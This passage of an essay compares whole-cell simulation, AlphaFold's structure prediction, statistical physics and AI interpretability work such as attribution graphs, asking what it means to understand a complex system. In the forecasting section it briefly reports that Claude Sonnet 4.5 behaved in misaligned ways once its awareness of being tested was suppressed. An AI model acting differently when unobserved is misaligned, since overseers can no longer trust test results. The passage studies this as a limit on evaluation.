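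Karr and colleagues adjusted some parameters until the simulated cells grew at the observed rate and had the right chemical composition, so agreement on those points did not test the model. They then compared the model with data they had not used. It correctly predicted more than 100 times as much flow through the main sugar-burning pathway as through two smaller ones. Its concentrations of small molecules were within a factor of ten of those measured in *E. coli* for all the molecules in one dataset and 70 per cent of those in another. A factor of ten is a loose standard, and the measurements came from a different species. Much of the data used to build the model also came from other species, because *M. genitalium* is hard to work with in the laboratory.

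The best-known test deleted each gene in the simulation to see whether the cell could still grow and divide. The model classified 284 genes as essential and 117 as non-essential, and these classifications matched experiments 79 per cent of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of this bacterium's genes are essential. The experiments, by John Glass and colleagues, found that about 370 of its 476 protein-coding genes were. If the share is similar among the 401 genes in the test, labelling every gene essential would be right about 78 per cent of the time. But the model classified only 71 per cent of them as essential, and choosing that many at random would be right only about 62 per cent of the time, so the model does contain information about which genes matter. It can also show what goes wrong without them. Some simulated cells could make nothing at all. Others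 grew almost normally at first and then slowed as they ran out of protein, in some cases more than a generation later.

### Learning from wrong predictions

Karr and colleagues learned the most from gene deletions where the model was wrong. They measured the growth of 12 mutant strains, and a third of the results disagreed with the simulation.

In one case, the model predicted that bacteria without the gene *lpdA* would die, although earlier experiments had listed the gene as non-essential. New measurements showed that the mutant survives but grows much more slowly than normal. Another enzyme was presumably doing part of the missing one's job. Karr and colleagues searched the genome for a similar sequence and found one clear match, *nox*, which lies beside two genes for the same group of enzymes. They calculated that the Nox enzyme would need to work at only about 5 per cent of its maximum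 rate to account for the mutant's growth. They concluded that it probably does fill in, but did not test this directly.

In another case, the simulated mutant grew too well. A backup enzyme was working too fast in the model because the researchers had taken its speed from a distantly related organism. Only a narrow range of speeds fitted both the mutant and the normal strain, and that range agreed with measurements from closer relatives.

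Karr and colleagues could trace each of the two errors to a particular enzyme because the parts of the model represented parts of the cell. Neither error would have been informative if the model had been a fitted curve.

The simulation also produced a regularity that nobody had programmed into it. The time a simulated cell took to start copying its chromosome varied by 64 per cent, and the time it took to finish copying varied by 38 per cent, but the length of the whole cell cycle varied by only 9 per cent. Karr and colleagues found that a cell that starts late has had longer to stockpile the building blocks of DNA, so it copies faster. This explanation takes one sentence to state, and a person can use it to work out what should happen in a cell that makes those building blocks more slowly. By the definitions above, it counts as understanding, at least of the model, and biologists can test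 whether it is true of the bacterium. But somebody still had to notice that the variation was strangely small and ask why, much as they would have with a real cell that they could measure perfectly.

Running the program doesn't save time either. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, a 2021 review, notes that simulating one division took about ten hours, roughly as long as a real division.

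### The unknown genes of a minimal cell

A simulation can include only what biologists know about a cell's parts, and a 2016 experiment showed how much they didn't know. Clyde Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute removed genes from a related bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, until they could remove no more without killing it or badly slowing its growth. The result, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. The team did not know the specific roles of 149 of these genes. According to *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome*, they could name a general type, such as a membrane protein, for 84 of the 149. They could not do so for the other 65.

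The number has fallen since. In *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) asked, as an engineer might, which functions a cell needs, and looked for genes that could perform them. Other groups compared sequences or ran experiments. In August 2026, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, examined 56 proteins that still had uninformative descriptions. Using computer-predicted protein structures as well as sequences, they found a likely relative or function for 16, which leaves 40. Experiments have yet to confirm these predictions, and the count excludes genes known only by their general type.

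Even some of the 16 remain puzzling. Several look like enzymes whose active site has mutated, so they probably no longer do what their relatives do. Others resemble toxins, antitoxins or defences against viruses, which a bacterium in a rich, virus-free medium should not need. Mushegian and colleagues offer two explanations that are relevant to anyone who does ablations. An antitoxin may do nothing for growth except block its toxin, so deleting it frees the toxin and kills the cell. Researchers also usually disable a gene by inserting DNA into it, which can disturb a neighbouring gene. In both cases the cell does die, but researchers can draw the wrong conclusion about why.

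These explanations don't cover every case. One antitoxin gene still matters for growth in the minimal cell, even though Hutchison and colleagues had removed the gene for its toxin.

### Simulations with more genes and more detail

Karr's colleagues moved on to *E. coli*, for which biologists have far more data. In 2020, Derek Macklin and others published a model covering 1,214 of its genes, about 43 per cent of the well-characterised ones. Not long before, *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes* had reported that more than a third of the bacterium's genes lacked any experimental evidence of function.

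The E. coli model helped find measurements that could not all be right, a use that *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* (2022) also emphasises. When Macklin and colleagues gave the simulated cell the reported numbers and speeds of the machines that make RNA and protein, it could not grow as fast as real bacteria do, even though each measurement had looked reasonable by itself. They also found that a cell may survive part of its life without any copies of an essential protein.

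Other researchers simulated JCVI-syn3A, a slightly larger version of the minimal cell that grows faster and has a more regular shape. In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) followed its reactions through a whole cell cycle. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) added the molecules' positions, the chromosome's motion and the membrane's changing shape as the cell divides. The program does not track individual atoms. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, simulating a 105-minute cycle took six days of computing, and simulating the copying of the chromosome required its own graphics processor. On average, the simulated cells divided within two minutes of the time real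 cells take.

The simulation also reproduced the number of ribosomes, the lifetimes of RNA molecules, and the ratio of copies of the site where DNA replication starts to copies of the site where it ends. These are substantial successes, but the researchers used imaging data to constrain how the cell grows and repeatedly refined the simulations against experiments, so the close match in timing is not entirely a prediction. The match is also weak evidence that the simulation includes all the important parts. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that the work on the 2022 model identified 30 essential genes with unknown functions. The simulated cell divides on schedule without these functions, although a living cell would die without any one of the genes.

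An abstract from the same project, *Fundamental Cell Behavior Emerges from Whole Cell Simulations of a Minimal Cell*, compares the minimal cell with hydrogen, the simplest atom and the first that physicists studied. Unlike hydrogen, according to the abstract, the cell can't be described by a small set of equations, and researchers can only simulate it. In practice, they soon want a shorter description anyway. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (2026), a more detailed study of how the chromosome separates, averaged 50 of the full simulations and used little from them beyond a short timetable. Chromosome copying starts at 5 minutes and ends at 50, the cell's volume has doubled by 65, and the cell divides at 105.

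### Virtual cells learned from data

Some biologists now hope to predict a cell's behaviour without first cataloguing its parts. They train neural networks on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells and use them to predict what a cell will do when someone switches a gene on or off. Such networks are often called *virtual cells*, although they don't simulate a cell's chemistry. In *The new era of predictive biology*, Kimmel (2026) argues that systems biologists' equations have failed to scale to complicated behaviour such as development or immunity, and that predicting the future state of a system *is* understanding it. He adds that testing every pair of genes in one type of cell would take about 100 million experiments, and that a good predictor could pick out the pairs worth trying.

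So far, the predictors have struggled to beat very simple rules. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models, five of them *foundation models* trained on data from large collections of cells. In one set of experiments, other researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of human cancer cells. The models were trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs.

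The rule they had to beat adds the two separate effects. If $y^{\varnothing}$ is the activity of every gene in untreated cells, measured on a logarithmic scale, and $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the activities after each single change, the prediction is

$$\hat y = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}.$$

Suppose a gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells, 7 after the first change and 6 after the second. The rule adds the two increases to the untreated level, so it predicts 8 after both changes. It uses no data on pairs of changes and assumes that genes never interact, yet every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error.

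Interactions between changes are the main reason to want a better method than adding up their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 cases, out of a possible 124,000, where the effect of two changes together clearly differed from the sum. None of the models identified these cases better than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells. The models rarely predicted that two changes would reinforce each other, and were usually wrong when they did.

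In a second test, the models predicted the effects of altering genes that were never altered in their training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average of all the responses in the training data. A linear model first trained on the same kind of experiment in a different cell line did best overall. Training on millions of undisturbed cells added little. This makes sense, because a record of which genes are active together does not show which of them would respond to an intervention.

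Earlier reports had been more favourable partly because they compared the models with weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the seven models, compared it with a model not designed for unseen genes, a rule that predicts no change, and a method that passes effects along an inferred gene network. Other teams have since confirmed that simple rules do well. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the leading deep-learning models with one such rule, and *Systema* (2025) found that averages performed about as well as three established methods across ten datasets. Averages can do well when many different changes disturb cells in similar ways, so a model can score well without having learned what any particular gene does.

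Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from April 2026, cites newer benchmarks on which foundation models do better by other measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out". These models lack an account of the cell's parts, and so far they have not clearly shown the predictive power that was supposed to make up for it.

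### A network already simulates itself

If understanding a system meant being able to predict it, as Kimmel's definition implies, interpretability researchers would have nothing left to do. Anyone with a copy of a language model can find out exactly what it will output, apart from the random choice of words, by running it. The copy is exact, whereas a cell simulation has to deal with unknown genes and guessed rate constants.

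They lack the shorter description. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of one that works. An imaginary clinic scores patients with chest pain, giving 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of a protein called troponin and half a point for being over 65, and subtracting 1 if there is a clear cause outside the heart. Patients with 2 points or more see a specialist quickly. If a patient has 1.5 points while the troponin result is pending, the nurse already knows that a raised result would bring the score to 2.5 and send the patient to a specialist. If a language model made the decision, she could run it with each possible result, but she would learn about only one case from each run.

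Interpretability research therefore works in the opposite direction from whole-cell simulation. Karr and colleagues started with short descriptions of many parts and did not know whether these would add up to a cell, whereas interpretability researchers start with a whole network and look for short descriptions of its parts.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Anthropic published its most ambitious attempt in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first built a second version of the model from parts that a person might be able to understand.

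Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a block of neurons. The researchers replaced the neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of reconstructing its own input, a transcoder learns to imitate what the neurons do, taking the same input and producing nearly the same output through a small number of active latents. Latents in one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer, so the imitation of layer $\ell$ is

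$$\hat y^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k\le\ell} W^{(k\to\ell)}a^{(k)},$$

where $a^{(k)}$ lists the activations of the latents in layer $k$ and $W^{(k\to\ell)}$ holds the learned weights from that layer to layer $\ell$. The result is called a *replacement model*. It is a rough copy. In an 18-layer research model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy. They run the original model, record the real output $y^{(\ell)}$ of each block of neurons, and add back the difference,

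$$e^{(\ell)} = y^{(\ell)} - \hat y^{(\ell)},$$

at every layer and position. They also fix where each attention head looks, and the numbers by which the model rescales its activations, at their original values. The corrected copy now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. And because so much is fixed, the input to each latent is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones.

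An *attribution graph* displays these sums. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active latents, the error terms and the most likely next tokens, and each link shows how much one node contributes to another. If a latent receives 3 units from one latent, 1 from another and 2 from an error term, a third of its input is unexplained. Nothing leads into an error term, because the researchers don't know what produced it. They then prune the graph, which typically removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

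The error terms resemble the minimal cell's unknown genes, in that researchers know they matter but not what they do. They are easier to track, however, because an attribution graph shows how much is unaccounted for at every node. In a cell simulation, a missing function can go unnoticed because the modellers have adjusted something else to fit the data. An exception is the energy budget of Karr and colleagues' simulated bacterium, where they could see that the modelled processes did not account for roughly half of the energy that real cells produce.

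In one published example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows two parallel routes. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then they see only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged their own attempts, so another team might arrive at a different number. Their estimate is still more informative than a collection of successes, and few other interpretability papers report a similar one.

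The graphs provide some understanding, but only of one prompt at a time, and with gaps. The researchers held the attention patterns fixed, so the graphs don't explain why the attention heads attend to particular parts of the text. For a task such as repeating a name from earlier in a text, that explanation is most of what anyone would want to know. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to attention later in 2025.

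Pafla and colleagues raise a different problem, that people can mistake abstractions supplied by the explainer for the model's own concepts. They regard features, circuits and graphs as surrogates that compress a model into something legible. That description fits part of the work. Lindsey and colleagues named the latents after looking at examples, and grouped similar ones by hand to make the graphs readable. Karr and colleagues also chose their 28 processes themselves. But such choices can be tested. Lindsey and colleagues strengthened or suppressed groups of latents in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph implied.

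They also found that the latent for adding a 6 to a 9 was active in texts that contain no written sums. One was a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. The year depends on when the journal began, so the model had to add the volume number to a date that isn't in the text.

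## Predicting protein structures without a theory of folding

Neural networks trained on cell measurements have yet to clearly predict better than simple rules, but prediction without a mechanistic account has worked far better for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists wanted to know which shape a given sequence takes, why that shape is stable, and how the chain reaches it. In 2020 a neural network, AlphaFold 2, predicted the shapes of most proteins it was tested on, although nobody had a general account of how chains reach their shapes. This is the best precedent for forecasting an AI model's behaviour without reverse-engineering the model.

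### How a chain finds its shape

Christian Anfinsen's group showed in the late 1950s and early 1960s that a protein can fold into its shape without help from the cell. Anfinsen's Nobel lecture, *Studies on the Principles That Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (1972), describes the experiments on ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids. Eight of these contain sulphur atoms that bond in pairs. They can be paired in 105 ways (7 × 5 × 3 × 1), only one of which occurs in the natural enzyme.

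The researchers broke ribonuclease's disulfide bonds and let them re-form while concentrated urea kept the chain unfolded. The product had about 1 per cent of the normal activity, roughly what would be expected if the bonds formed at random and only one of the 105 possible pairings worked. The researchers then removed the urea and added a small amount of a chemical that lets the bonds rearrange. The scrambled molecules gradually turned into normal ribonuclease. Anfinsen concluded that a protein's natural shape is the one with the lowest free energy in its normal surroundings, so the amino-acid sequence determines the shape.

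A protein's shape can also depend on its history, as in the case of insulin. The body cuts a section out of the insulin chain after it has folded. If an enzyme lets the finished hormone's disulfide bonds swap partners, the hormone becomes scrambled, because the remaining sequence no longer specifies the shape.

In *How to Fold Graciously*, Levinthal (1969) pointed out that a protein cannot find its shape by trying every possibility. He estimated that a protein of 150 amino acids has about $10^{300}$ possible configurations, of which it could try at most about $10^8$ in the few seconds it takes to fold. He thought short stretches fold quickly and guide how the rest folds. He also doubted that the final shape must have the lowest energy. Some mutant bacteria make an enzyme that assembles only below 37°C but is then stable up to 90°C, so explaining why a structure is stable doesn't explain how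 it forms.

A slight preference for the right local arrangement is enough to make the search manageable, as Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, showed with a simple model. Suppose a chain has 100 links, each with one right position and two wrong ones, and each wrong position costs an extra energy $U$. If the links move independently, the chance of finding them all right at a given moment is

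$$P = \left(\frac{1}{1+2e^{-U/kT}}\right)^{100},$$

where $kT$ is the typical energy of thermal motion. With no preference, $P$ is about $2\times10^{-48}$. If $U$ is $2kT$, it rises to about $4\times10^{-11}$, and at $4kT$ it is 2.7 per cent.

Biologists picture the result as a funnel. A chain has many loose, high-energy shapes and only a few compact, low-energy ones, so random steps that mostly lead downhill end up in the same place from different starting points. This explains how folding can be fast in general. But Dill and MacCallum (2012), in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, wrote that biologists still lacked a "folding mechanism", by which they meant an account that would explain, before anyone had collected the data, why different proteins fold by different routes and at different speeds. A record of one protein's every movement would not qualify. This is the same distinction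 between simulating and understanding that whole-cell models raise.

### Simulating the atoms

Physicists can in principle predict a protein's shape by calculating the forces on its atoms and the surrounding water, moving everything a tiny distance, and repeating. *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen et al., 2011) did this for 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, using Anton, a supercomputer built for the purpose. In simulations covering up to a millisecond, the proteins folded and unfolded more than 400 times in total. For eight of them, the typical folded shape was within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of the measured one. The study used the same set of force equations throughout. These equations failed to keep one protein in its natural shape, so the study substituted a related protein.

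The simulations also showed that most of the proteins followed one main folding route, and that the parts that settled first were those that already tended to take their final form in the unfolded chain. Two proteins had two distinct routes. A person could apply this short description to another small protein, and the researchers reached it by simulating the proteins atom by atom.

The method did not extend to most proteins. Dill and MacCallum noted that it worked only for small, simple shapes and did not accurately predict how stable a protein would be. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) attributed this to the amount of computation required and the difficulty of describing the forces accurately enough. John Jumper knew the approach well, since he had co-written an earlier study that used long simulations, *Atomic-Level Characterization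 of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010).

### Learning from related proteins

AlphaFold 2 relies instead on evolution. Species inherit versions of the same protein that differ in sequence but fold in nearly the same way. Suppose half of the known versions have a positively charged amino acid at position 12 and half have a negative one, and likewise at position 87. If the two positions varied independently, a quarter of the versions would have positive charges at both. If none do, the positions probably touch, because two positive charges side by side would push the protein apart, so a mutation at one position survives only when the other changes to match. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers turned to statistical methods like this around 2010, as it became clear that physics alone would not reach atomic accuracy.

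The program first collects related sequences and, where they exist, known structures of similar proteins. One part of the network then works on two tables together, one of the sequences and one of every pair of positions in the chain. It updates the table of pairs in a way that encourages consistent distances. If position A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, for example, A cannot be more than 10 from C. Another part places the amino acids in space. The network then feeds its result back in and repeats the process three times. It learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment.

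Biologists test such programs in a contest called CASP, held every two years since 1994. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, so nobody can fit a method to the answers. The usual score is

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4},$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids placed within $d$ ångströms of their measured position. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. In 2012, Dill and MacCallum reported that the best predictions reached 85 for only about 10 per cent of the proteins. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, according to DeepMind. CASP also ranks teams by adding up how far each one beats the average on each protein. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives AlphaFold 2's total as 244.0 and the runner-up's as 92.1.

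DeepMind called this a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge, and Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. Some papers, such as *Proteins Inside the HSP60/HSP10 Fold Under a Constant Electric Field*, maintain that the folding problem "remains far from solved". The two sides are mostly addressing different questions, since DeepMind predicted which shape a sequence takes and its critics want to know why and how it folds that way.

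AlphaFold 2 did draw on some theory. Its designers knew that positions in a protein that touch each other tend to change together over evolution, and they knew why. They also built the geometry of three-dimensional space into the network. They could do without a theory of folding only because experimenters had spent decades determining protein structures one at a time.

### Did AlphaFold learn physics?

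In 2022, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues tested whether programs like AlphaFold 2 had learned anything about the folding path. These programs build a structure in stages, which the researchers compared with experiments on how real proteins fold. The stages contained some information about the path, but a trivial method using features such as chain length predicted it better. The stages also did not match the intermediate shapes or folding speeds measured in experiments.

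James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued the same year that AlphaFold had nevertheless learned an approximate energy function, which distinguishes good shapes from bad ones. They gave it candidate structures without any related sequences and found that its confidence scores ranked them very well. On their account, the related sequences help AlphaFold find roughly the right shape among all the possible ones, and it then uses the learned energy function to evaluate and refine that shape.

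Both findings can be true, because a network could learn which shape has the lowest energy without learning how a protein folds into it. But an accurate energy function should also show when a mutation makes a shape less stable, and AlphaFold 2 largely fails to predict the disruption that such mutations cause, according to a review by Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*. One likely reason is that the Protein Data Bank mostly contains proteins that fold well, so the network was trained on few examples of sequences that don't. It seems able to reject badly wrong shapes, but not to weigh small differences.

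Proteins that can take two shapes provide another test. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of predictions with several versions of AlphaFold, including AlphaFold 3. They found both shapes for about 35 per cent of the two-shape proteins that were probably in the training data, but for only one of seven that were not. They concluded that some of the successes came from memorized structures. Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues obtained both shapes of KaiB, part of a bacterial clock, by dividing its relatives into groups of similar sequences and giving AlphaFold 2 one group at a time. The two teams have since disagreed about how much of this success is due to the sequences and how much to memorized structures.

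In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues devised a harsher test for AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, which predict how a protein binds other molecules. They altered the pocket where an enzyme binds ATP. In one version, they replaced every amino acid that touches ATP with glycine, the smallest, which removes most of the attraction. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The models mostly still placed ATP there, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

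The model's accuracy depends on staying near its training data. A model that had learned why ATP binds would have changed its prediction when those reasons were removed. A defender could fairly reply that evolution would never produce such a protein, so a biologist who studies natural proteins loses little if a model gets it wrong. Developers have since put some of the physics back. Boltz-2, released in 2025, can penalise overlapping atoms during prediction. Microsoft's BioEmu, published the same year, was trained on long atomic simulations and measured stabilities as well as known structures, so that it could predict the range of shapes a protein takes.

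### Looking inside protein models

If a network predicts protein structures well, researchers might learn biology by examining how it works. Most such research has studied protein language models, which learn by filling in hidden amino acids, much as a language model predicts missing words. These models learn which amino acids resemble each other and which positions touch in the folded protein. But Cai and colleagues write that such a model has no representation of the forces that drive folding.

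MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* (2025) describes how Onkar Gujral and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one of these models. The autoencoder expanded the activations of, for example, 480 neurons into about 20,000 latents. The researchers had Claude compare the latents with what biologists already knew about each protein. The latents corresponded most often to protein families and certain functions, such as particular metabolic processes. Other groups have found latents for the active sites of enzymes, for sulphur bonds like those in ribonuclease, and for zinc fingers, a common structure in proteins that bind DNA.

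A group at Georgia Tech later traced circuits in the protein language model ESM2 using cross-layer transcoders, a method Anthropic had applied to Claude. AMIR Lab, the group's account of the work, describes a latent that detects a three-letter pattern essential to a large family of enzymes called kinases. The researchers also introduced mutations into a small bacterial protein. A mutation that improves the protein's function activated an additional latent related to stability, while one that destroys its function left most of the circuit inactive.

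Almost all of this is rediscovery, partly because researchers name latents by matching them to known features, a procedure that can't recognise an unknown one. The Georgia Tech group says that its ability to interpret features is "bounded by our current biological knowledge", and Gujral expects to learn new biology only once the models are much more powerful. Elana Simon and James Zou came closest to a discovery when they found a latent active on a protein whose database entry did not mention the corresponding pattern, which another database confirmed was there. This is useful for correcting databases, but biologists already knew the pattern. None of these groups has reported a new biological mechanism that an experiment then confirmed.

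A more basic reason for doubt is that interpretability explains the model rather than the world, as Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight*. If a model has learned a shortcut, a perfect account of how it works will describe the shortcut. They cite single-cell models whose attention patterns reflect which genes are active together rather than which genes control others.

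This objection doesn't hold for AI safety, where researchers want to understand the model itself. Finding that a network places ATP based on similar proteins it has memorized would teach a biologist nothing about ATP, but it is exactly what someone would need to know when deciding whether to rely on the network.

### Orbits without gravity

The clearest example of prediction without mechanism involves planetary orbits, where the mechanism is well known. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting stars, and it predicted their future positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The model's forces were wrong. The formula that fitted them best did not resemble Newton's, and it changed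 when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

A model can predict a planet's position without any account of force. A planet that orbits one star follows an ellipse, so anyone who fits an ellipse to its past positions can predict its future ones. Kepler described planetary motion this way decades before Newton explained it. The ellipse and the law of gravity give the same predictions until conditions change. If a second star passes by, the planet leaves its ellipse, and calculating its new path requires the law of gravity.

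Posner and colleagues conclude that researchers can't count on extracting explanations after training and must encourage a model to learn mechanisms in the first place. There is some support for this in later work by Ziming Liu and colleagues, who reported in 2026 that a transformer learned to fit ellipses once they made its outputs continuous and added noise to its training data. When they also restricted it to the planet's most recent positions, which are too few to fit an ellipse reliably, it began to represent forces. But ordinary training sometimes produces a recognisable mechanism too. The network that adds on a clock face learned its trigonometry from examples of sums alone. What a model learns seems to depend on whether there is a shortcut that is easier to learn.

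### Forecasting a model's behaviour

AlphaFold 2 shows that people can predict a complicated system accurately without tracing how it works. The same might be true of AI models. Developers already forecast a language model's average prediction error this way, because it falls in a regular pattern as the model's size, training data and computing budget grow. A more ambitious forecaster could learn from records of what many models did in many situations, and predict what a new model will do in a new situation. Records from earlier versions of a model could help in the way that the sequences of related proteins help AlphaFold 2.

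Some of the conditions that helped AlphaFold 2 also hold for predicting the behaviour of language models. Researchers can collect data on a model's behaviour much faster than biologists can determine protein structures. But a protein sequence usually has one main shape, which an experimenter can measure, while a language model's behaviour depends on everything in its context. Behavioural data can also be misleading. A forecaster trained on the original tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have missed the misaligned behaviour that appeared once researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

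Predictors like these tend to be least reliable for changes absent from their training data. In an example from genetics given by Cai and colleagues, Enformer, a model that predicts gene activity from DNA, performs well across the genome but often gets the direction wrong when predicting how the same gene's activity differs between two people. Confidence scores do not always show which predictions to distrust. They did a poor job of separating successes from failures among 614 newly designed proteins tested in the laboratory.

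Kimmel points to protein design as evidence that prediction can work well beyond known examples. The model ESM3 produced a working fluorescent protein unlike any known natural one. But protein designers can make many candidates, test them and discard the failures. Someone who must show that a widely used AI model will not do serious harm can't discard the cases where the forecast was wrong. The most worrying situations are also rare or impossible to stage, so a forecaster would have few examples to learn from.

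A mechanistic explanation doesn't automatically do better in those situations, because it may be incomplete or describe a circuit that the model stops using when the context changes. An explanation of how Gao and colleagues' sparse model counts brackets did predict an error that nobody had yet observed, but it covered only one small circuit. A contest like CASP could compare the two approaches fairly. Organisers would alter a model or its situation in ways that no team had seen, and teams would submit their forecasts before anyone ran it. Teams that had studied the model's internals would compete against teams that had only records of its past behaviour.

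## Statistical physics and systems of very many parts

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein shapes from examples, but physicists can sometimes use a theory to predict what an enormous number of parts will do together, without following any single part. People who doubt that anyone can explain a neural network component by component often appeal to this kind of physics, and some theorists now want to develop a version for these networks.

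### Anderson's argument

The best-known statement of the limits of reduction in physics is *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), by a solid-state physicist at Bell Laboratories. Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, including living bodies and minds. He rejected the claim, which many particle physicists seemed to take for granted, that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the world from them. New properties appear at each level of complexity, and scientists need new concepts to understand them, so in his view biology is not just applied chemistry, and chemistry is not just applied physics.

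One of Anderson's examples is ammonia, which has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. Chemists describe the molecule as a pyramid with nitrogen at the top. But under quantum mechanics the nitrogen can slip through the triangle of hydrogens, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. A state that doesn't change over time must be an equal mixture of both pyramids, so it is symmetrical, as the laws are. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but twice the weight, and it inverts at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts. Symmetrical laws can therefore produce lopsided objects if the objects are large enough, which physicists call *broken symmetry*. Anderson challenged his readers to predict ammonia's behaviour from quantum mechanics without first thinking of the pyramid.

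His other main example is superconductivity, in which some very cold metals carry current without resistance. By his count, physicists had every law they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. The explanation, which John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957, is based on electrons forming pairs. So superconductivity could be explained by its parts, but physicists who knew the laws of those parts still didn't know to look for pairs.

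Anderson called the relation between a system and its parts "intellectually a one-way street". He thought it would be almost impossible to work up from the parts to the system, but that taking a known phenomenon apart could be very fruitful, and he gave the reduction of genetics to biochemistry as an example. Most circuit research goes in the direction he recommended, since researchers choose a behaviour and then look for the parts responsible. His argument is a better objection to listing every feature in a model first and then trying to work out the model's behaviour from the list than to this work.

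McKenzie (2025) writes in the review *Emergence* that researchers often succeed by finding an intermediate scale at which new entities, such as electron pairs, form and interact only weakly with one another. Researchers who study features and circuits are trying to find such a scale in a neural network, although nobody has shown that features and circuits interact weakly enough for this approach to work.

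### Removing every second spin

Physicists do have a way to get from small scales to large ones, and the Ising model is the simplest place to see it. The model consists of spins, each either +1 or −1, that tend to agree with their neighbours. In a chain, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

$$e^{K(s_1s_2+s_2s_3+s_3s_4+\dots)},$$

where $K$ is the strength of the coupling between neighbours divided by the temperature. The model is a crude picture of a magnet, in which atoms act like tiny compass needles. If most of the spins line up, the material is magnetised.

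Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed variables by a few that summarise them. In the chain, we can do this exactly by removing every second spin. Only two terms involve $s_2$, and adding up its two possible values gives

$$e^{K(s_1+s_3)} + e^{-K(s_1+s_3)} = 2\cosh\big(K(s_1+s_3)\big).$$

This is $2\cosh 2K$ if $s_1$ and $s_3$ agree, and 2 if they differ. If the two spins were direct neighbours with a coupling $K'$, agreement would be more likely than disagreement by a factor of $e^{2K'}$. Setting this factor equal to $\cosh 2K$ gives

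$$K' = \tfrac12\ln\cosh 2K.$$

The result is another Ising chain with half as many spins and a new coupling, so we can repeat the step. If $K$ starts at 1, it becomes 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. After three steps, neighbours in the new chain are spins that were eight places apart in the original chain, and they barely influence each other. The coupling shrinks toward zero from any starting value, because $\cosh 2K$ is less than $e^{2K}$ and so $K'$ is always less than $K$. At any temperature above absolute zero, spins far enough apart are therefore nearly independent, so the chain never becomes a magnet and has no phase transition.

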